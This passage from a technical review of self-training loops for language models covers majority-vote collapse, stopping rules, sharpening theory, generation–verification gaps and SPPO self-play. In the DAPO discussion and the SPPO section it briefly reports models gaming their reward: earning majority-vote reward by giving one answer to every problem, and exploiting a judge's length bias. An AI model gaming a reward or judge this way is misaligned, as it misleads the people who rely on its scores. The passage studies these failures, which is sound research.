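Labels can become less accurate even if the Solver hasn't become worse. In *AERO* (2026), another loop that writes its own questions, majority votes were right only 35 per cent of the time by the fifth round, which the paper attributes to harder questions. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) drew its questions from a pool of unlabelled problems, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. The Solver learns from wrong labels in the same way whether they come from harder questions or a weaker model.

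### Fifteen rounds on Qwen3-4B

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for fifteen rounds each. The plain loop in the table trains the model on its own answers, marked against an answer key, without special selection. STaR trains on the model's own correct solutions, Absolute Zero has a program check the answers to tasks the model invents, and R-Diverse is a later relative of R-Zero designed to keep the questions varied.

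| Method | Best accuracy (%) | Round of best | Accuracy at round 15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 | 9 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 | 7 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 | 9 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

All six methods improved and then declined. The plain loop lost 14 points from its peak even though it used the answer key, while R-Zero, which relied on majority votes, lost only 4.4. Label quality therefore can't be the main reason these runs differ.

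*When Updating Stops Being Learning* labels the run that peaked in round 4 "R-Zero" in its opening analysis, but its appendix labels the same run as the plain loop and lists R-Zero separately, with a peak in round 9. In the R-Zero paper's experiment with the same base model, performance had already declined in round 4, so a round may involve different amounts of training in the two papers.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. The paper labels them as accuracy on MATH, but elsewhere it reports 68.0 per cent for the untrained model on that benchmark. They look more like the average of seven maths benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 42.6. If so, the plain loop gained almost nothing before its long decline.

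For the plain loop, Wang, Li and colleagues also sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in the run.

| Plain loop | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (%) | 41.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Pass@8 (%) | 73.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

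According to the text, the decline began in round 9, but accuracy was already almost 5 points below its peak in round 8. Pass@8 fell by 20 points between rounds 4 and 15. Wu, Li and Liu described self-improvement reversal, in which pass@1 keeps rising while variety shrinks. Here pass@1 and pass@8 both fell, so the model was losing its ability to solve some problems even with eight attempts.

Four common warning signs fluctuated without giving a clear signal: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over the next token) and two measures of repeated wording. The number of distinct correct solutions fell by 47 per cent from the peak to the end, so counting repeated phrases apparently misses a loss of variety in methods. But that number barely changed until accuracy peaked, so it would not have given much warning either.

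### The information-gain measure

Wang, Li and colleagues propose to stop a loop when its new training text no longer contains anything that the previous round's text did not. They measure this with Pythia-160M, a small language model that has no other part in the loop:

1. Train a fresh copy of the small model on the questions and answers from the previous round, with one pass over the data.
2. Use it to score the text of both rounds. The score is the average negative log probability per token, which is high when the text is hard to predict.
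3. Subtract the previous round's score from the new round's score.

In symbols, the information gain of round $t$ is

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the round's training text and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average score. If the small model scores 1.00 on the old text and 1.20 on the new, the gain is 0.20. Training stops once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

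If the small model fitted the old text perfectly, $C_t$ would equal the KL divergence of the new text from the old plus the change in entropy. These two terms can cancel. Suppose the old solutions used algebra half the time and a diagram half the time, and the new ones use algebra 90 per cent of the time. Treating each choice of method as a single token, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the change in entropy is −0.37, so the gain is zero. The reverse shift gives a gain of 0.88. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the loop is repeating itself or that its output is becoming less varied. Both are reasons to stop, but the measure does not distinguish a harmless plateau from the start of a decline.

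In all six runs, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The models selected by the stopping rule had an average accuracy of 46.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 for the models from round 15 and 47.2 for the best model in each run. When the researchers repeated the plain experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and again with Python programming tasks, the gain first fell below the threshold one round before the peak. Because the rule requires a second low round, it would have stopped training at about the peak.

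This is good evidence that the measure works as a rough stopping signal, but stopping when accuracy on held-out problems had not improved for two rounds did slightly better, averaging 47.0 per cent. The measure's main advantage is that it requires no labels, so a project with some labelled problems to spare doesn't need it. The measure can also fail when the task changes. In a run that switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak, until the researchers retrained the small model on programming text.

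There is less evidence about why accuracy falls. Many quantities shrink as training stabilizes, and some might drop to a tenth of their starting value at about the right time to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test stopping rules based on the other warning signs.

Two further results support the idea that a loop uses up its data. Adding selected outside problems after the stopping point raised the average of their full method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar samples, from 53.6 to 55.7 per cent. In *RemoteZero* (2026), which concerns geospatial reasoning, test accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent after the first round to 71.3 after the sixth, but the last round added only half a point. Substantial gains resumed when the pool of training data grew. The six-round run levelled off without declining, so a plateau need not lead to a fall, at least within six rounds.

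### Collapse under majority vote

A majority-vote reward can fail much more abruptly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward based on the correct answers. Each training step used 16 problems and 32 answers to each. They measured average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems.

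When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME exams, training on majority-vote answers reached the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers, roughly double the model's starting score. Some of this gain may have little to do with the vote, since *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that label-free training can appear to work because of spurious rewards or contaminated data.

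On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in the run trained with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of that run's final accuracy, and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving slowly. One pass over DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once, and repeated problems cannot be the cause. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

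As accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. It wrote almost random text, then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem. Identical answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong, as in the SeRL run without difficulty limits. In one example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model reasoned correctly but still gave "0" as its final answer.

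*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a milder result for a single problem: training drives the probability of the likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This alone would leave a model giving its original majority answers, which are often correct. Something close to this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the update is zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large training set prevents this because it keeps supplying new problems on which the answers disagree. Giving the same answer to every problem is then an easy way for the model to reach agreement on all of them.

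The information-gain measure might miss this kind of collapse. Random text is hard to predict, so the small model would probably score it as new information.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Early stopping. They held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step.
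- Fixed labels. The starting model voted on every problem once, and training used those stored labels throughout. Accuracy was about as good as with constantly updated votes, and training was much more stable.
- Easier problems. They kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's answers agreed most, which requires no answer key. Three passes over this subset, again about 1,090 steps, produced no collapse and came close to the result of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

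The fixed labels are the most informative of the three because many of them were wrong, yet they did not cause a collapse as long as the model could not change them. R-Zero lies between fixed labels and labels the model can change, since its labels stay fixed within a round and change between rounds.

Later work suggests that the collapse is common. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models on several subjects, using majority voting and a reward based on the model's own confidence. Every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed under prolonged training. That model remained stable with majority voting on MATH, but with the confidence reward its performance also collapsed after about 200 steps.

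### Rise and collapse with an external grader

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* claims that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics. Lin (2026) gives a counterexample in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*. He trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward. A grader gave each program 1 if correct and 0 if not, so the model had no part in the scoring.

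In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Lin attributes the rise to useful behaviour the model already had, and the fall to continued training that narrowed the range of programs it wrote and overwrote its general coding ability. The tasks and the objective stayed the same throughout, so the model was not forgetting an old task while learning a new one. Penalties that kept its parameters or outputs close to earlier ones did not prevent the collapse.

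That was a single run from one random seed. For the main comparison, Lin trained models in ten successive stages of 20 steps, with three to five seeds for most methods, and tried three ways to limit the damage:

- Early stopping returns to the best model from each stage and passes it on to the next. It also limits the next stage to three steps more than the last one took to peak. If a stage peaks at step 12, the next one lasts 15 steps.
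- CARE, a method Lin designed, keeps a record of how earlier stages affected the model and uses it to decide what to carry forward.
- GRPO, the alternative to Reinforce++ in the SeRL experiments, replaces REINFORCE.

The table gives average pass@1 at the end of the ten stages.

| Pass@1 at the end (%) | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5 | 13.8 |
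| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| GRPO | – | 20.7 |
| GRPO with CARE | – | 20.4 |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0 |

For the larger model, early stopping and GRPO each did much better than plain REINFORCE. The difference between early stopping and GRPO is too small to interpret, because early stopping was run with only three seeds and its 95 per cent confidence interval was 14.1 to 28.0. If the staged runs also started from around 25 per cent, none of the methods finished above the starting model on average.

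GRPO did not prevent the collapses within a stage, but with it the losses did not accumulate from one stage to the next. Under both algorithms, pass@1 fell by about 17 points from its peak to the end of a stage. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved on GRPO alone in two of three seeds, but a collapse in the final stage of the third seed lowered the average to 17.0. The drop usually began around step 17 of 20, which leaves little time to react. A single run on Google's Gemma-3-4B also rose to 32.8 per cent and ended at zero.

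### Self-scoring and continued optimisation

The DAPO experiment is the clearest test of self-scoring because its two runs differed only in their reward. The model trained on its own votes collapsed, while the one trained with correct answers kept improving, so self-scoring explains the collapse. The run with fixed labels suggests that the danger comes from letting the model change its own target.

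Self-scoring cannot explain Lin's results or the decline of the plain loop, because neither model scored its own answers. But the DAPO run with correct answers shows that continued optimisation does not always cause a collapse within the same number of steps. The training settings may account for much of the difference. Shafayat and colleagues used an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same problem, and a learning rate one tenth of the fifteen-round experiment's. No experiment has varied the reward and these settings together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

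The training reward can help distinguish the two failures. In the DAPO run, the reward rose while held-out accuracy fell, so the model had found a way to earn reward without solving problems. In Lin's runs, performance fell on the measure the training was meant to raise. A model that is exploiting its grader should not lose reward, which suggests that the optimisation itself failed. Researchers without an answer key could detect the second failure from their own logs, but they would need some labelled problems to detect the first.

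Most of these runs used reinforcement learning, and the results may not transfer directly to preference pairs. A DPO loop usually labels its pairs once per round, so the labels stay fixed while the model trains on them. If all the answers to a problem agree, a majority vote produces no pair, so a model that started giving one answer to everything would soon run out of training data. Both features should make a sudden collapse less likely, but they offer less protection against a slow decline. SPIN, the one method in the fifteen-round experiment that trains on preference pairs, lost 10 points between rounds 7 and 15, although its chosen answers did not depend on the model's own judgement.

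## What theory says about the limit of self-training

A model that trains only on its own answers and its own scores receives no new information about the world, because processing data cannot add information about their source (the data-processing inequality from information theory). Many self-training loops still raise accuracy for a round or two, so these gains must come from better use of what the model already contains. Theory can explain these gains and why they run out, but it is less successful at explaining why performance sometimes falls.

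### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-training as sharpening, which means moving probability onto the answers the model itself scores highest. In their account, this can improve a model's answers because computation is limited. A model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching an enormous number of texts.

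Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose every answer has two tokens, and the model starts with X 60 per cent of the time and with Y 40 per cent of the time. After X, three second tokens are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.20. After Y, one second token has a 90 per cent chance, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with X and misses it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer once its probability is above one half, so training that raises this answer's probability from 0.36 to 0.51 would be enough for greedy decoding to find it.

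The simplest score is the answer's log probability. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and the previous model serves as the reference, the exact solution for one round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The table starts with three answers that have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

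| Probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 50 to 98 per cent if A is right and falls from 30 to 2 per cent if B is right. The training is the same in both cases because the score does not depend on which answer is right.

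If a test consists of many such problems, with A right on 60 per cent of them and B on the rest, accuracy rises over three rounds from 42 per cent to 49, 56 and then 60. It can't rise further because the model then gives A almost every time. Pass@4 falls from 87 to 63 per cent over the same rounds. In this example, sharpening raises accuracy only if A is right on more than 37.5 per cent of the problems.

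Updating the scorer makes this happen faster. If the initial model kept scoring the answers, the odds of A against B would grow by a constant factor each round, and A's probability would reach 0.78 after two rounds. If the latest model scores them instead, the odds are squared each round, and A's probability reaches 0.87 after two. The ranking of the three answers is the same either way, so updating the scorer doesn't improve the model's judgement.

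Huang and colleagues tested whether more likely answers are better, using seven models and six tasks. For every pairing of model and task, the most likely of 50 sampled answers was right more often than a single random sample, but it beat greedy decoding in only some pairings. Sampling more answers sometimes made the results worse, either because the starting model was poor at the task or because the most likely answers were too short to include any reasoning. Training Phi-3.5-Mini to imitate its most likely answers raised accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 19 per cent on MATH but only 2 per cent on GSM8K. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Each experiment had only one round.

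### The cost of finding the likeliest answer

A loop can reinforce only the answers it samples, so the cost of sharpening depends on how often the likeliest answer comes up. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest answer to prompt $x$. It is 2 for the three-answer example and 1,000 if the likeliest answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$.

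For long answers, $C$ can be enormous. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens and each has a 90 per cent chance, $C$ is about 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues also analyse a looser goal, in which the model may settle on any answer nearly as likely as the best one. This goal needs far less coverage. They also show that an algorithm with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers can avoid the dependence on $C$ for some simple classes of model. The loops described in earlier sections mostly sample from the current model and have no such bonus.

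### The generation–verification gap

Sharpening helps only if the model's scores favour right answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity that researchers can measure before any training. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of model $f$, and let $f_w$ be the same model after its answers have passed through a filter based on its own scores. The generation–verification gap is

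$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

For example, suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its judge accepts 70 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 28 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy among the kept answers is 54 per cent, a gap of 14 points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, just as labels that are 50 per cent accurate give no net push. The relative gap divides each problem's gain by the share of its answers that were wrong, which here is 14 out of 60, or 23 per cent.

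Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then checked its own answers in several ways: giving the probability that an answer was correct, writing a justification followed by a mark, or comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

Measuring the gap before training avoids counting better answer formatting as self-improvement, which a before-and-after comparison would do. In self-training loops with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy after the first round was higher than the filtered answers could explain, because the models had also learned to put their final answers in the format the benchmark expected.

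When models judged answers by writing a justification and giving a mark out of ten, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap did not, partly because a stronger model has less room to improve. Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, because their gaps were zero or negative under nearly all the methods. This conclusion may be too strong, since the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 had a gap of 3.4 points in their experiment on combining checks when it rated answers by the probability of being correct.

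The gap also depends on the task:

- On trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41 per cent correctly, but its gap was below 1 point. Smaller versions did no better. A model that has not learned a fact has little basis for checking it.
- On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the same large model solved 9 per cent, and filtering raised this to 26 per cent. Versions with up to 7 billion parameters had a gap of about zero. Checking a Sudoku grid is easy in principle, but a model still has to be able to carry out the check.

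### How the gap closes

Song and colleagues also ran the loop for several rounds on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers by the probability it assigned to "correct", the gap vanished after one round.

Rising accuracy alone would not close the gap this fast. If the judge in the example above stayed equally good and each round reproduced the filtered answers, accuracy would rise from 40 per cent to 54, 67, 78 and then 86, so the fourth round would still add 8 points. The remaining errors are probably ones the judge cannot recognise, because the filter has already removed many of the others. Pass@k supports this explanation, since it rose over the rounds for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, as in the sharpening example. Song and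 colleagues suggest that the models could not verify rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones.

Different checks catch different errors, so combining them can widen the gap modestly. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, each of the three main checks alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the closing of a related gap with a pair of differential equations. They use the average negative log probability of an answer as a measure of uncertainty. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and $U_v$ is that of the best answer after the model has filtered its own samples. Both fall at a rate that depends on the difference between them:

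$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a\,E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -b\,E, \qquad a > b$$

where $E$ increases with the gap $U_s - U_v$. If $E$ is roughly linear in the gap, both curves fall exponentially towards a limit. Suppose the uncertainties start at 10 and 6, $a$ is twice $b$, and the gap halves in each pass over the data. $U_s$ then goes from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, and $U_v$ from 6 to 4, 3 and 2.5, with both approaching 2. Each gain is half of the one before.

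Sun and colleagues report that exponential curves fit their runs on several models and datasets. The equations summarise the shape of a run but do not derive it from how the model learns. They also have the odd implication that a model can end up better if it starts with worse answers and the same filtered ones. If $U_v$ starts at 6, for example, raising the starting value of $U_s$ from 10 to 12 lowers the limit from 2 to 0. This assumes that both models have the same coefficients, which they probably would not.

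A more serious limitation is that uncertainty measures confidence rather than correctness, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an uncertainty of zero, the best possible value. The equations also allow a plateau but not a decline, because neither kind of uncertainty can rise while the gap is positive.

### A guarantee for repeated self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory of sharpening from one round to many. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of $n$ prompts and scores them by log probability. Training then fits the difference between the answers' implicit rewards to the difference between their scores. The score difference contains more information than an ordinary preference label, which records only which answer is preferred.

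The paper's central quantity is $\kappa_t$, the coverage coefficient $C$ for the model after round $t$. A large $\kappa_0$ means that the starting model spreads its probability thinly. For a single round, the paper proves that there are hard cases in which any method fails on a share of prompts of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. Failure means that the new model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of no more than one half. Four times as many samples halve this bound.

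After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the likeliest answer $y_T^*$ has a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-1/2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples per round. The starting model enters only through the second term in the numerator, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds because $q$ is below 1. The paper concludes that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

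The result rests on several assumptions:

- Training finds the exact optimum. The set of possible models must contain the solution to each round's problem, and training must reach it, which real rounds seldom do. The paper adapts the proof to a simple linear class of models and lists full transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an open problem.
- The model keeps a minimum confidence $c$. On every prompt and in every round, including the start, its likeliest answer must have a probability of at least $c$. For the 200-token answer above, $c$ would be below one in a billion.
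- The likeliest answer has a clear lead. The logarithm of its probability divided by the runner-up's must be at least $\gamma$. This is 0.51 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, but 0.03 for 0.31 and 0.30, which makes the bound about 16 times weaker.
- The KL penalty is weak. In the proof, its weight $\beta$ must be at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.014 for 5,000 pairs. Many of the DPO loops use about 0.1. At 0.014, one exact round would raise every probability to roughly the 72nd power, so a single round would nearly complete the sharpening.

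The second assumption undermines the claim about poor starts. Since the starting model must also meet the minimum confidence, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the fading term can never be larger than the permanent term. Take $c = 0.01$, $\kappa_0 = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$. The permanent term is 10, and the fading term goes from 10 to 3.0 and 0.9 over three rounds. The total falls from 20 to 10.9, and further rounds can't bring it below 10. Under the paper's definitions, repetition therefore improves the bound by at most a factor of two. The fading would matter more if the minimum applied only to later rounds, but the proof would then assume much of the confidence it is meant to establish.

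### Stability and correctness

The guarantee covers how much probability the final model gives its own most likely answer, not whether that answer is right. In the three-answer example, the model meets the criterion equally well when B is the right answer and accuracy has dropped to 2 per cent. The model that collapsed under majority voting and gave nearly every problem the same final answer would also come close to meeting the criterion, if it reached that answer in the same words each time.

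*Why Self-Rewarding Works* presents the decline of $\kappa_t$ as a safeguard against model collapse. But a model that always gives the same answer has a $\kappa$ of 1, the lowest possible value. An upper bound on $\kappa$ therefore prevents a model from becoming too diffuse, but allows the loss of variety seen in longer runs. For chat requests, the criterion may not be desirable, because there are many good ways to advise someone about a basil plant, and a model that gives one wording more than half the time has lost most of them.

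The guarantee also does not cover the rubric-based judge in the original Self-Rewarding experiment, although Huang and colleagues cite that experiment as consistent with their theory. Their proof relies on the score being the model's own log probability, so that the most likely answer always scores highest. A judge with a rubric can give a less likely answer a higher score. Suppose it gives answer C two points more than A and B. With $\beta = 1$, one exact round raises C's probability from 0.20 to 0.65. This corrects an error that sharpening by log probability would have reinforced if C is right, but introduces a new error if C is merely the longest answer. Huang and colleagues note that a judging prompt fits their general definition of sharpening, but they did not test one, and their proofs of convergence also use log probability.

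Falling scores in real runs therefore don't contradict the theorem. Accuracy can fall while every assumption holds, because the likeliest answer may be wrong. Real loops also break the assumptions in ways that match several of the failures:

- CREAM's account of forced choices between equally good answers describes a margin close to zero.
- A judge that favours length, or gives different marks on different readings, supplies a score other than the log probability.
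- Lin's programming runs lost reward as training continued, so they clearly did not reach the optimum that the proof requires.
- Loops that reuse their prompts, or discard more ties each round, have fewer fresh samples than $n$ suggests.

### When the starting model knows little

In a data-scarce domain, a model's most likely answer may be a common misconception. Suppose a model gives the misconception 30 per cent of the time and the right answer 2 per cent of the time. Sharpening by log probability drives the probability of the right answer towards zero, and extra rounds or samples push it closer. A judge that could identify the right answer could prefer it, but with eight samples per prompt the right answer would appear for only 15 per cent of such prompts. The trivia results suggest that the judge often couldn't identify it.

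Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that lasting self-improvement requires a model that can simulate and modify its own operations. This is a hypothesis about future systems, and that ability would not by itself give a model facts that its training data lacked.

Outside information can change the outcome, and it can come from a stronger verifier. When Song and colleagues kept the generator fixed and used stronger models as the verifier, the gap widened. With a fixed verifier, the gap narrowed as the generator became stronger, because the errors were harder to detect. Sun and colleagues find that adding a limited amount of outside data to the verification step has about the same effect on the final result whether it is added early or late. A project with few expert labels may therefore not need to use them all at the start.

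Researchers can also use a small labelled set to test whether a self-training loop is worth running. The model answers each labelled question many times and filters the answers by its own scores, and the researchers check whether filtering raises accuracy. If it doesn't, training on those scores will probably improve little beyond formatting. Song and colleagues note that the same labels can help tune how much weight the scores receive, or reverse the scores if the model tends to prefer its wrong answers.

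## Self-play and judge-based methods compared

"Self-play" has two meanings in this field. In SPIN, the human answer always counts as better than the model's, so no judge is needed. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and related methods, a separate preference model compares the model's own answers with each other. SPPO therefore depends on a judge, as Self-Rewarding does, but its judge is not the model being trained and stays the same in every round.

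### The game in SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, began with a weakness of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and so cannot represent circular preferences. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 90 per cent, no set of three scores can fit those preferences.

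SPPO instead treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the judge picks the winner. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model beats more than half the time. In the example, that model gives each answer a third of the time, because every answer then wins exactly half of its comparisons.

Let $P_t(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats a random answer from the current model. The ideal update is

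$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\; e^{\,\eta P_t(y)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. This is the exact DPO solution with the win probability as the reward and $\beta = 1/\eta$. If the current model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they win 54, 38 and 58 per cent of the time. With $\eta = 1$, their new probabilities are 51.9, 26.5 and 21.6 per cent.

Wu and colleagues approximate this update by minimising a squared error for each answer:

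$$L_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta) = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\,\big(\hat P_t(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\right)^2$$

where $\hat P_t(y)$ is an estimate from a few sampled answers. Unlike DPO, this loss gives each answer its own target, so an answer that usually wins has to become more probable. The initial push on an answer is also proportional to $\hat P_t(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so a 55 per cent winner gets an eighth of the push of a 90 per cent winner. DPO starts every pair with the same weight, however narrow the win.

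Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, provided that longer runs use smaller steps. Their experiments, however, used a step size of $\eta = 1{,}000$ and kept only the last of three models. With circular preferences, the latest model can move away from the equilibrium. In the example, its KL divergence from the equilibrium changes in each round by $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\eta P_t}] - \eta/2$. The average of $P_t$ is always ½, so by Jensen's inequality this change is never negative. If one answer beats all the others, the update moves towards that answer.

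SPPO is a form of Nash learning from human feedback. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as the special case in which the current model serves as its own reference. Direct Nash Optimization, another method in this family, relies more on outside models. According to Wu and colleagues, its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss, and GPT-4 both scores the answers and supplies some of them.

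### SPPO round by round

Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts without their answers, a third in each round. The model wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared the answers, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst. They also ran iterative DPO and IPO (a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin) with the same prompts and judge for comparison. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

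| Win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |

After one round, the Mistral models trained with SPPO, DPO and IPO scored within about a point of each other. SPPO pulled ahead later, when the DPO and IPO scores fell. However, the DPO baseline seems weak. Snorkel, a public model also trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting model, with the same prompts and judge, scored 26.4. SPPO leads Snorkel by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 over the DPO baseline.

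PairRM, the judge used in training, ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, although IPO's win rate on AlpacaEval was 8 points lower. A team that used PairRM to choose between them would have picked the wrong model. Wu and colleagues think IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

SPPO improved other skills less. Mistral's average on the six leaderboard benchmarks rose from 65.7 to 66.8 in two rounds, then fell to 66.4. Llama-3's average rose in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3, but more than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by a point.

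These 2024 results suggested that SPPO could avoid the usual decline. After the third round, picking the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised Mistral's win rate by 3.6 points, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the model had not begun to exploit the judge. *RSPO* (2025) later extended SPPO to five rounds and did find over-optimisation, in which training keeps fitting the model to the judge's preferences after real quality has stopped improving. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model helped. *S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another weakness. The judge can assign a high probability of winning to one of two nearly identical answers, and SPPO then trains the model strongly on a trivial difference. *S-SPPO* therefore adjusts the win margin for how similar the answers are in meaning.

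### Comparisons on the same model

The SPPO experiments kept the judge fixed and varied the loss. Comparing SPIN with a self-judged loop requires starting both from the same model, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did in their Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested SPIN-Fair, in which the reference answer is always the preferred one, but the model's judge picks the worst of several generated answers as the rejected one.

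The table shows these results alongside those of two experiments that compared a model's own judge with an outside one. SCIR, by Zhou and colleagues, used Mistral-7B, and CREAM, by Wang, He and colleagues, used Llama-3. The Llama-3 scores are average accuracy on five tasks, and the others are length-controlled win rates. "Best" is the highest score after any round of preference training.

| Model and method | Seed data | Added during the loop | Rounds | Start | Best | Last |
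|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPIN | 5,000 answers, 1,871 ratings | about 16,000 answers | 4 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SPIN-Fair | as above | about 16,000 answers | 4 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own judge | as above | none | 4 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B, own judge | over 5,000 answers, 2,000 ratings | none | 3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
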